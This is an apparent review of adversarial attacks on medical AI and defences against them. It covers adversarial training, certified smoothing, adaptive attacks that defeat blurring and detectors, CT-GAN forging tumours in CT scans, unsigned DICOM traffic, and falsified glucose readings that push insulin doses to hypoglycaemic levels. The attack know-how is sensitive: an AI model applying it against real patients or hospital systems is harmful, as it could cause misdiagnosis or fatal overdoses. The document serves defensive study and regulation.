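In the journal version, Wang and colleagues also tested whole slides. They added a pattern built in the same way to every small square of tissue in each slide, then asked SlideChat, a vision-language model, diagnostic questions. Its accuracy at predicting oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79 to 61 per cent. Across all the slide-level tasks, its accuracy fell less, from 54 to 49 per cent.

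### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the best-established defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for an image *x* with correct label *y*, the permitted change *δ* that raises the loss *L* most. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing the parameters *θ* that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data (E). In practice, the computer runs PGD on each image in a training batch, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch. Training takes several times longer because every adjustment needs a new attack.

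If the true maximum loss for an image were low, no permitted change could fool the model on it, but PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They argued that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. This is good evidence for the images they tried, but not proof.

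In the pathology study, adversarial training restored almost all of ResNet's performance on the kidney task and raised its AUC on the stomach task from 0.000 to 0.595 under the strongest of the three attacks. It also removed most of the difference between ResNet and the transformer. After this training, ResNet did better at every attack budget on kidney cancer, while the transformer did better at the two larger budgets on stomach cancer.

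The defence did not protect against AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. AdvDrop succeeded on 56 to 69 per cent of tiles against the ordinary ResNet and on 69 to 76 per cent against the hardened one, depending on the attack's strength. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore warn that this defence requires knowing precisely what type of attack to expect.

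### The cost on clean images

Adversarial training lowered ResNet's AUC by only 0.006 on unaltered kidney slides and 0.028 on stomach slides. Performance on unaltered images can fall much further with a larger perturbation budget. In *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025) trained networks on microscope images of brain tumours with a budget of 8/255, about 20 times the largest used for the kidney models. Their method treats tiles from the same patient as related, both when generating attacks and when training the network. Under PGD at that budget, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on single tiles from 5.5 to 57.2 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered tiles fell from 83.1 to 66.4 per cent.

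Even the 57.2 per cent may be too high. Malik and colleagues used attacks of only ten steps, which pushed the network's features away from their original values without directly targeting the final classification. A longer or more direct attack might succeed more often.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested one explanation for why resisting attacks makes a model worse at its ordinary job. Using five sets of small medical images, they altered each training image so that a model assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new model trained only on these images still classified unaltered tissue images with 59 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class), compared with 11 per cent for guessing. It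 could only have learned from faint patterns that the alteration had changed and that people do not recognise.

Those patterns carry real diagnostic information, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them. This lowered balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent on the tissue images, and by between 2 and 12 points across all five datasets. But under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained models kept 57 to 74 per cent accuracy, while the ordinary models dropped to almost zero.

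The hardened models were also more accurate on images degraded by blur, compression and similar damage in four of the five datasets. On damaged tissue images, accuracy rose from 25 to 46 per cent. A hospital with variable image quality might therefore accept lower accuracy on clean images even if it never expects an attack. But Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and damaged them artificially, so a full-size clinical system could behave differently.

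### What a certificate promises

Adversarial training does not establish whether a better attack exists. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small adversarial change has little influence on the result because the random noise is much larger.

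In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability of the winning answer and *p*B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change within a radius of

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses, *σ* is 0.5, and 90 per cent of the noisy copies give the same answer. Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

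This radius measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so if an attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.64 allows only about 0.4 of a grey level each. Changing every value by Wang's full 20 grey levels would give a total change of about 30, far outside the certified radius.

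The certificate covers only changes within the radius, so a larger change might alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Adding more noise extends the radius but obscures the image. On ImageNet, their smoothed model was both correct and certified on 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67 per cent. At a radius of 3, those figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent.

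The software can only estimate the vote probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that this sampling usually takes tens of thousands of classifications per image, and they present a method that reduces the computing by a factor of nearly ten. With 100 tiles per slide, as in the kidney study, the usual method would need over a million classifications for one patient.

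A wrong diagnosis can still receive a certificate. A model that called every slide benign would receive one for every slide. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that an image can also receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it, and the guarantee then applies to the wrong answer. The guarantee usually does not cover small rotations. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "certified" could persuade a buyer to drop other security measures, which seems a reasonable fear in a hospital where few people will know what the radius measures.

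Medical work on certificates is at an early stage. *SafeMed-R1* applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about scans, but it adds noise only to the image, so the certificate does not cover changes to the wording of the question. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify how far a model's stated confidence can drift from its real accuracy, which ordinary smoothing does not cover. They sorted predictions into bands by confidence and calculated a limit for each band. For vision transformers, the limit held in 90 to 99 per cent of bands when the test images resembled those used to set it. For a small ResNet on less similar images, it held in as few as 23 per cent. The method approximates how quickly confidence changes around each image, so its limits are weaker than a strict guarantee, and Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory.

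### Attackers who know the defence

Wang and colleagues first tried to stop their own attack by blurring each slide image before the model received it. Blurring removed much of the noise and largely restored accuracy, though it also removed detail that pathologists need. The researchers then recalculated the noise to account for the blurring. Accuracy fell sharply again on all seven models, a failure that a manufacturer running only the first test would have missed.

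They also tried robustness tokens, extra trained inputs meant to keep a transformer's features stable. Accuracy rose only from 12.3 to 14.4 per cent on the model used to build the attack, and fell from 48.7 to 10.0 per cent on Prov-GigaPath, another of the seven models.

The second experiment with the blur is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on circumventing defences, defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

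Such testing is easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they had chosen from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of these defences had run adaptive attacks of their own, but the attacks that succeeded were mostly simpler. One defence replaced part of the network with a function that jumps abruptly, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker. A harmful change may still exist, and an attacker can look for it by trying small changes and watching the scores.

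A sound test therefore gives the attacker access to the whole system, including any blurring, compression or detector in front of the model. The tester chooses a loss that rises as the model gets closer to a wrong answer, allows enough steps, and tries several methods, including at least one that doesn't use gradients. The tester should also count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose three attacks each fool the model on 20 per cent of images. The average is 20 per cent, but if no two succeed on the same image, an attacker who can choose among them will succeed on 60 per cent.

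AutoAttack automates part of this work. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), it has become the standard benchmark, and the public framework RobustBench uses it to compare models. It is a sensible minimum, but Tramèr and colleagues insist that no automatic test can replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

Wang and colleagues trained a small network to detect attacked images. It recognised 99.7 per cent of them and passed 98.7 per cent of clean images, but those rates are for the kind of noise it had learned to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues evaded many detectors with adaptive attacks that made an altered image's internal features match those of a genuine image. A detector that flags 1.3 per cent of clean squares would also raise about 13 false alarms on an untouched slide of 1,000 squares.

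Some published defence figures fail a basic check. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) report that combined defences for a skin-lesion classifier blocked 72 per cent of adversarial inputs. They describe an attack using Nightshade, a tool for poisoning the training data of image generators, but present the results as protection against evasion attacks on a finished model. They give no perturbation budget or number of steps for the evasion attacks and describe no adaptive test. Their call for standard robustness benchmarks is reasonable, but the 72 per cent figure cannot support a claim about any product.

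### What a manufacturer could tell a regulator

To make a truthful claim about robustness, a manufacturer should name the attack and the limit on changes to the image, rather than write "robust to adversarial attacks". For the brain-tumour model above, the claim might read: "The model classified 66.4 per cent of unaltered tiles correctly, and 57.2 per cent under a ten-step white-box PGD attack on its features, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value." The manufacturer should add which patients the tiles came from, whether the test covered the complete product, and which attacks it left out. For a smoothed model, it could give the percentage of images that were both classified correctly and certified at a stated radius.

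"Robust" can also describe a model that copes with ordinary variation between images, rather than with attacks. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses the word for models that give consistent results despite differences between medical centres, such as different stains and scanners. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) reports that pathology foundation models remain fragile under realistic changes of stain, blur and compression. A regulator would want separate results for these changes and for attacks.

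There is no agreed minimum score for robustness to attacks, and the studies above show why one would be hard to set. Their attack budgets range from 0.06 to about 25 grey levels, a factor of 400, so a model could pass easily at the smallest budget and fail completely at the largest. Smoothing certificates measure the total change to an image, while most attack budgets limit the change to each pixel, and there is no simple conversion between the two. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Wang and colleagues want robustness evaluation to be mandatory before deployment, but a regulator would still have to choose the budget and the minimum score.

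That choice depends on how likely an attack is. The hardened brain-tumour model loses 16.7 percentage points of accuracy on clean tiles and gains 51.7 on attacked ones. It would have the higher average accuracy only if an attacker altered at least about a quarter of its tiles. Preventing a single deliberate misdiagnosis might justify a larger loss of accuracy on clean tiles than that average suggests, but nobody has good figures for how often to expect one.

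## Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

Adversarial training and smoothing both rely on the assumption that the image, apart from faint noise, is a true picture of the patient. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) described an attack that breaks this assumption by adding lung tumours to the CT scans of healthy people or removing them from the scans of people with cancer. The altered scans deceived both radiologists and a cancer-screening model.

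A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections that together form a three-dimensional image. A scan of the lungs can have over 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Radiologists search these scans for nodules, small round masses of tissue. Most nodules under 8 mm across are benign, but larger ones may be cancerous.

### How the network fills in part of a scan

A whole scan was far too large for the image-generating networks of 2019, so the software works on a small cube of lung, 32 voxels on each side. It blanks out the centre of the cube, and a neural network fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. Photo editors use the same technique, called in-painting, to remove people from pictures.

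The network that fills the gap is the image-producing half of a generative adversarial network, the design that Zhou and colleagues used on mammograms. Mirsky and colleagues trained one network on cubes that all contained a nodule of 10 to 16 mm, so it fills any gap with a large nodule. They trained another on cubes with only tiny benign nodules, so it replaces a tumour with harmless tissue. The software then blends the cube back into the scan and adds noise to match the scan's grain. The result needs no manual retouching, so malware could complete the whole process before a radiologist opens the scan.

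Mirsky and colleagues needed less training data than Bortsova and colleagues supposed. They used a free public collection of 888 scans, which yielded only 169 large nodules, and rotated, flipped and shifted these to make 11,323 examples. Training took 26 hours per network on one graphics card.

### From the scanner to the archive

Hospitals store and send scans using a standard called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). Huq and Alves explain in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* that DICOM defines both a file format and a way of exchanging files over a network. Each file contains the image and a header with details such as the patient's name, the type of examination and the machine used. DICOM dates from the 1980s, when hospital networks had no connection to the internet, and its design assumes that the other machines on the network can be trusted.

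CT scans, like mammograms, reach the radiologist through the picture archive (PACS). An attacker could alter a scan in the archive, on the network, on the PC that controls the scanner, or on the radiologist's workstation.

With a working hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues entered its radiology department and hid a small device on the connection between scanner and archive. Using a medical dummy as the patient, they confirmed that they could intercept and manipulate scans, because the image data travelled unencrypted. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not switch on encryption because "it is not common practice".

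The test covered one hospital and required someone on the premises. In the separate experiment with radiologists, they read altered scans from the public collection, so nobody made a diagnosis from a scan altered in transit.

### Three radiologists and a screening model

The three radiologists, who had two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The software had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. The other 20 were untouched, and half of those showed real cancer.

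The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the cases with added tumours. They declared 94 per cent of the patients with removed tumours healthy, according to the paper's introduction, but its detailed results give 81 out of 90 readings, or 90 per cent. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans, so poor reading does not explain the errors. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one of the three radiologists noticed anything odd, a patch of noise where the software had removed a tumour.

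Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, five of each kind. Added tumours now deceived them 60 per cent of the time, and removals 87 per cent. Each figure appears to be based on only 15 readings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The warning probably helped less with removals because they leave no suspicious nodule to examine. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers.

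The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, automatically pasting real nodules into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten fakes, helped by severed airways and mismatched noise. This radiologist knew that some scans were fake, so the fairer comparison is with CT-GAN's 60 per cent in the second trial. The paper instead compares the result with CT-GAN's near-perfect success against readers who had not been warned.

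The screening model, which had won a $1 million competition in 2017, reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. Mirsky and colleagues' results show that it still flagged 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the software had removed, although they write that the attack fooled it completely.

### Why a robust classifier does not help

As with the altered mammograms, the image itself is false. The added nodules average 14 mm across, so a good model ought to report them, and a more accurate model would report them more reliably. A radiologist can overrule software fooled by imperceptible noise, but here the radiologist sees the same false tumour as the software, and their agreement makes the diagnosis look more secure.

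Confirming that a scan has been altered requires evidence from outside the scan. A biopsy could expose an added tumour, but only after the patient had received a frightening diagnosis, which may be all the attacker wanted. If the attacker had removed a tumour, nobody would order a biopsy because the scan would look clean. A repeat scan could also be altered, since it would travel over the same network, and Mirsky and colleagues found that they could make a false nodule appear to grow from one scan to the next. They also describe blackmail in which the attacker alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones.

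### Recognising newer fakes

The 2019 experiment had only three readers, none with more than seven years of experience. Better evidence now comes from researchers who make synthetic tumours to train diagnostic AI and who test the tumours' realism by asking radiologists to pick out the fakes.

In *FreeTumor*, Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) showed 13 radiologists 90 CT scans. Half contained a real tumour or other lesion, and half contained a synthetic one placed in a healthy organ. The radiologists knew where each lesion was and that some were fake, but they recognised only 51 per cent of the fakes. Their overall accuracy was 61 per cent, so they also mistook about three in ten real lesions for fakes. Experience helped, as the six most junior radiologists recognised only 41.5 per cent of the fakes.

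Radiologists' accuracy was closer to chance in two smaller studies. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), one radiologist judged 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules in full lung scans and got 56 right. In *MATS* (2026), four radiologists judged 40 scans of a rare tumour and were right 56 per cent of the time. None of these three studies tested tumour removal, which was harder to spot than addition in 2019.

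X-rays are two-dimensional, which makes them easier to fake than CT scans. Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, unaware that ChatGPT had produced half of them. Only seven realised that some were artificial, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they told them from real X-rays with 75 per cent accuracy, and experience made no difference in this study. The fakes often looked too perfect, with smooth bones and very symmetrical lungs. They were still clinically convincing, with a diagnostic accuracy of about 92 per cent for real and fake images alike, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be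 Hard To Spot*.

General-purpose AI models were no more dependable. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, sorted 85 per cent of the images correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted only 56 per cent correctly.

Those X-rays showed no real patient. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to tampering by giving two newer image generators a real, healthy X-ray and a description of the disease to add. Four radiologists recognised 34 per cent of the results as fake, compared with 56 per cent when the generators worked from text alone. They mistook only 8 per cent of genuine X-rays for fakes. However, they saw the X-rays as square JPG and PNG images, and a hospital's viewing software might have revealed more.

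*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a specialised detector that outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. Fakes from an unfamiliar generator are harder to detect, so *HexMIL* (2026) trained its detector on CT scans altered by one generator and tested it on scans altered by others. Image editors can now also add or remove a lesion on a written instruction, which widens the range of possible fakes. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) responded by building a detection benchmark that covers 19 conditions.

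An attacker with access to a detector can make many fakes and keep the ones it doesn't flag. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) examines this problem for image collections that accept X-rays from outside. It concludes that an image passing checks of its pixels does not establish that it came from an X-ray machine, and that establishing this requires a record of where the file came from.

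### Signing and encrypting scans

A digital signature can provide part of that record. The scanner calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the file, and the check fails if even one voxel has changed. Encryption protects the scan while it crosses the network, but the file could still be altered in the archive. DICOM's *Supplement 41*, which introduced signatures to the standard, notes that this encryption provides no check on the file over its lifetime.

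If only some of a hospital's scanners sign their scans, an attacker can delete the signature from an altered scan so that it looks like one from an older machine. The viewing software therefore has to reject unsigned scans, or at least warn about them. Signatures also detect only changes made after signing. If malware on the scanner's own PC alters the image first, the scanner may sign the altered image, and every later signature check will succeed.

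Watermarks, signals hidden in the image itself, are harder to remove. But *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) points out that they usually degrade the image and that there is no standard for them. A recent design, *VeriOrigin* (2026), can locate an alteration and restore the original image, but it is fragile on MRI scans.

DICOM has offered encryption since about 2000 and signatures since 2001. General security standards already call for data integrity, and NIST, the US standards institute, built a laboratory copy of a hospital imaging network to work out suitable protections, which it describes in *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*. Even so, Eichelberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that very few scanners could encrypt or sign. Hospitals had little reason to request these features while most of their other equipment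 lacked them, so manufacturers had little incentive to add them. Hospitals also lacked a practical way to distribute and renew the keys across machines from many manufacturers. Signatures typically remain trustworthy for only a few years, so a long-term archive needs extra measures such as certified timestamps.

The newest figures on encryption come from Huq and Alves, writing for the security company TrendAI, who identified 3,627 DICOM servers open to the internet in late 2025. Only five of them, or 0.14 per cent, used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Others may encrypt on a different port, and archives left open to the internet are probably worse protected than most. An earlier count found over 3,800 exposed servers in 2023, so the number has hardly fallen.

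Nobody seems to have counted how many scanners sign their images. Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use signatures, although some suppliers offered them. In 2026, Tordjman and colleagues were still recommending that hospitals sign X-rays when they are captured. Under DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), software that claims to support signatures must check them "wherever possible", but making that claim is optional. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, is a draft revision of the cryptography. Eichelberg and colleagues expected manufacturers to support signing once hospitals made it a condition of purchase.

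## False sensor readings and insulin dosing

A doctor normally looks at a scan before anyone acts on it, but a glucose reading can change a patient's treatment within minutes. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, mostly at home, and some rely on software to calculate the dose. In a false data injection attack, an attacker feeds that software false measurements through a sensor or the link that carries its readings, without tampering with the model.

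In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) tried this on a glucose management system. In such a system, a sensor on the patient's body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone app by Bluetooth. The app passes it to a cloud server, where a model uses recent readings, meals and insulin doses to forecast the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app then displays a recommended dose or sends it to an insulin pump.

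The researchers were interested in a commercial app, DreaMed Advisor Pro, but its algorithm is secret, so they attacked a published forecasting model, a type of neural network designed for sequences. They used one version for each of six patients and another for all six together, with eight weeks of recorded data per patient.

Fully automatic pumps may not yet be exposed to this attack in the same form. In 2025 Mitra and colleagues wrote that the automated insulin delivery systems then on sale did not use machine learning, though they expected some to adopt it soon. Several authorised apps that recommend doses already used it.

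### What the attacker can reach

The attacker in this experiment can change only the sensor's readings, but can also read data on meals, insulin doses and finger-prick tests by compromising the phone. The attack is black-box, and the attacker has none of the training data. However, the attack software ranks possible changes by their effect on the model's loss, so a real attacker would presumably need to see the model's forecasts or build a good substitute model.

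Elnawawy and colleagues altered recorded data rather than breaking into a Bluetooth link, which they assumed was possible based on published exploits. In 2024 they knew of no reported attack on a glucose management system in use, but the assumption is reasonable because insulin equipment has a poor security record. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) describes early experiments showing that an attacker could use an unencrypted wireless link to deliver a lethal dose from at least 20 metres away. Mitra and colleagues found a recall affecting over 90,000 insulin pump users over a potential weakness in remote controllers. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps because someone nearby might have been able to change their settings. Those weaknesses involved direct control of the pump, but falsified sensor readings can cause an overdose even if the pump itself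 is secure.

### How often the forecasts changed

The attacker wanted the model to forecast high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low. The researchers counted a forecast as high above 125 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) for a fasting patient and above 180 two hours after a meal. The false readings had to lie between the relevant threshold and 499, the highest value in the data. The table gives the success rates for the patients who were hardest and easiest to attack.

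| Patient's real glucose | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

The attack worked more often on fasting patients because it needed a smaller change in their readings. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients were harder to attack because their richer histories produced a more robust model, but they did not test this.

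As with the altered CT scans, much of the problem is the false input rather than the model. An attacker might therefore need only a believable series of high readings, without any optimisation software.

### From a false reading to an overdose

The researchers describe the possible result as a fatal overdose, but they calculated no insulin doses. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the harm would arise. Suppose the patient's true glucose is 150 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The usual correction is:

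dose = (reading − target) / fall per unit

The right dose is (150 − 110) / 50, or 0.8 units. If an attacker changes the reading to 200, the dose becomes (200 − 110) / 50, or 1.8 units. That lowers the patient's glucose by 90, from 150 to 60, which is below the usual threshold of 70 for hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar.

The same arithmetic gives a general rule:

final glucose = target − (reading − true glucose)

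The effect of one unit of insulin cancels out of the calculation, so with a target of 110 mg/dL, a dose based on a reading more than 40 mg/dL too high takes any patient below 70. This ignores food, exercise and insulin still active from earlier doses, all of which a real calculator has to account for.

If the app doses from a forecast instead of the current reading, an error in the forecast has the same effect as an error in the reading. Without an attack, the models' 30-minute forecasts were typically off by about 18 mg/dL. An overestimate of that size would leave the patient at about 92 mg/dL, which is safe.

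Under this rule, some of the successes in the table would be harmless. A forecast of 130 for a fasting patient whose true level is 110 counts as a success, but it adds only 0.4 units of insulin and leaves the patient at 90. The same forecast for a patient already at 65 would lead to a level of 45. Attacks on patients with low glucose are therefore the most worrying, and the success rates alone don't show how many attacks would cause injury.

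A patient whose glucose has dropped to 60 mg/dL can often recover by eating sugar, but has to notice the drop first. Severe hypoglycaemia can cause a coma or death. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a paper on detecting false data from bedside monitors, describes a covert attack that keeps readings below the alarm threshold during a real emergency. Similarly, an attacker who kept reporting 200 while a patient's glucose fell would keep the low-glucose alarm from sounding, and the app might recommend more insulin.

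### Why false readings have to look plausible

An app can easily reject a glucose reading of 5,000. It can also flag a jump from 90 to 300 in five minutes, or a steep rise when the patient has not eaten. Read-only access to the phone changes nothing by itself, but it can let an attacker see when the patient eats and time a false rise to follow a meal.

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, built such restrictions into an attack on software that asks up to eight health questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and predicts whether the person is likely to die within four years. Liu wrote 247 rules for altered answers. Some limit a single value, while others require values to be consistent with each other. Under these rules, a man recorded as pregnant is changed back to "not pregnant", and a young adult's body mass index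 cannot drop from 35 to 18.

Liu ran six white-box attacks, using the same gradient methods used on images, on data from 1,000 people whom the model had classified correctly. Average success ranged from 33 per cent for FGSM to 65 per cent for AutoAttack. These averages cover seven perturbation budgets, the largest of which lets an answer move from one end of its range to the other. At the smallest budget, 5 per cent of the range, AutoAttack succeeded 37 per cent of the time. For age, that budget allows a change of about three years. Many of the other questions have yes-or-no answers, which cannot change by 5 per cent, so it is hard to say what such an attack would look like on a real form.

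Liu also reports 97.6 per cent success in producing clinically plausible examples, meaning that 41 of 42 combinations of attack and budget passed an initial check of physiological limits. The figure does not measure how many altered patient records a doctor would believe. The paper gives a rule for glucose in people with diabetes as an example, but glucose was not among the 50 features tested, so the study does not establish how well false glucose readings would pass as real. It does show how to build plausibility into an attack.

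### Searching the whole system for weak points

The maker of a dosing app may not know which sensor, phone or router a patient will use. DreaMed Advisor Pro, for instance, works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and with any approved conventional meter. A weakness that looks minor in one device can become serious when combined with a weakness in another. If a pump leaks its commands, the leak alone doesn't give an attacker control over the dose, but it can help an attacker who can falsify the meter's readings choose more effective values.

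Mitra and colleagues therefore analyse the complete system. They use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, even if no single part has broken. The analyst starts with a diagram of the devices and people involved, the data they exchange and the actions they control. The analysis then has five steps:

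1. Name the unacceptable losses, such as a patient's death.
2. Identify the hazards that could cause them, such as hypoglycaemia.
3. List the actions the system controls, such as injecting insulin.
4. Work out when each action would be unsafe, for example when a false reading has inflated the dose.
5. Set constraints that would keep the hazard from causing the loss.

The researchers applied this to d-Nav, an authorised system that recommends insulin doses. In their scenario, an attacker exploits a known, unpatched weakness in the patient's home Wi-Fi router to intercept data between the glucose meter and the cloud server, then replaces a reading with one chosen to cause an overdose. The model forecasts the wrong glucose level, the calculator recommends too much insulin, and the patient or pump delivers it. Every device except the router could be working as designed. The scenario was hypothetical,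 and nobody attacked a d-Nav system.

Doing this by hand takes a long time and requires knowledge of medicine, machine learning and security. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates much of it. An analyst gives the tool the system diagram, the device's documents and a description of its model. The tool extracts the technologies mentioned in the documents, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system, and searches a public database for the ten most recent vulnerabilities in each. A language model selects the vulnerabilities that could let someone inject false data. Finally, a language model writes an attack scenario in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

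The researchers tested the tool on five authorised devices. They checked the selected vulnerabilities by hand and generated scenarios for the ones they confirmed.

| Device | Purpose | Vulnerabilities selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density on CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
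| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents. Of the 57 vulnerabilities it selected, 36 (63 per cent) were relevant. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 it had rejected and found none relevant. Fourteen of the 36 relevant vulnerabilities had no patch yet.

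Hallajiyan and colleagues report that 95.3 per cent of the attack scenarios were accurate. This figure averages the five percentages in the table, so the single scenario for KIDScore D3 counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR combined. Counting each scenario once gives about 32 correct out of 36, or 89 per cent. The accuracy ratings came from two other language models, and nobody carried out the attacks.

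Speed is the tool's clearest advantage. It needed at most 192 seconds per device, while the researchers estimate that an analyst would need five and a half hours for IDx-DR. The tool had a perfect score for technologies, but its results are still incomplete because manufacturers leave many technologies out of their public documents. The search also favours new vulnerabilities. All but one of the 36 dated from 2025, although medical equipment often runs old software with older weaknesses. The tool is therefore a good way for a manufacturer, who has the full specifications, to start a security review. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person check the output.

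### What each defence misses

An authenticated link would block the Bluetooth attack that Elnawawy and colleagues assumed, because the app could verify that each reading came from the sensor unaltered. It would not help if the attacker had compromised the sensor's own software, or changed the reading on the phone after the app had checked it. Electromagnetic interference can also distort readings in some glucose meters before they are sent, so the app would receive a false value that still passed authentication.

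Plausibility checks can catch a false reading from any source, but only if it looks wrong. The 200 mg/dL in the dosing illustration is an ordinary reading after a meal. Stricter checks would catch more attacks but also reject more genuine readings, perhaps when a patient's glucose is changing fast and the app is most needed.

A dose limit does not depend on the readings, but it is hard to set because the right dose varies so much. A limit of 2 units would allow the 1.8 units in the illustration, while a limit of 1.5 would block the 2.8 units that the same patient needs at a true level of 250. The pump also needs a limit on the total over several hours, or an attacker could cause many small overdoses. Neither limit prevents an attacker from making the patient's glucose look low so that the app recommends too little insulin.

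Software can also look for unusual sequences of readings and doses. Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns*, studied attacks that change the insulin dose directly. They used pump and sensor records from 34 children and 13 adults to simulate the attacks and train detectors. Underdoses, which a dose limit cannot stop, were harder to detect than overdoses, for which the detectors' AUC was over 25 per cent higher. Attacks were also harder to detect in children than in adults.

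Detection may also work worst for patients whose diabetes is hardest to control, because a false high reading looks less suspicious in someone who often has real ones. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier glucose attack to twelve patients and trained three detectors to flag false readings. When they trained one detector on all the patients' data, it caught a smaller share of the false readings for a patient whose glucose was often abnormal than for one whose glucose was usually normal.

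Training only on the three patients who were hardest to attack increased the share of false readings caught by 27.5 per cent for one detector and 16.8 per cent for another. The third detector caught them all whether it was trained on three patients or twelve. But the researchers used only one attack method, which targeted the forecasting model, not the detectors. An attacker who knew about a detector could look for false readings that evade it, as others have done with detectors for altered images.

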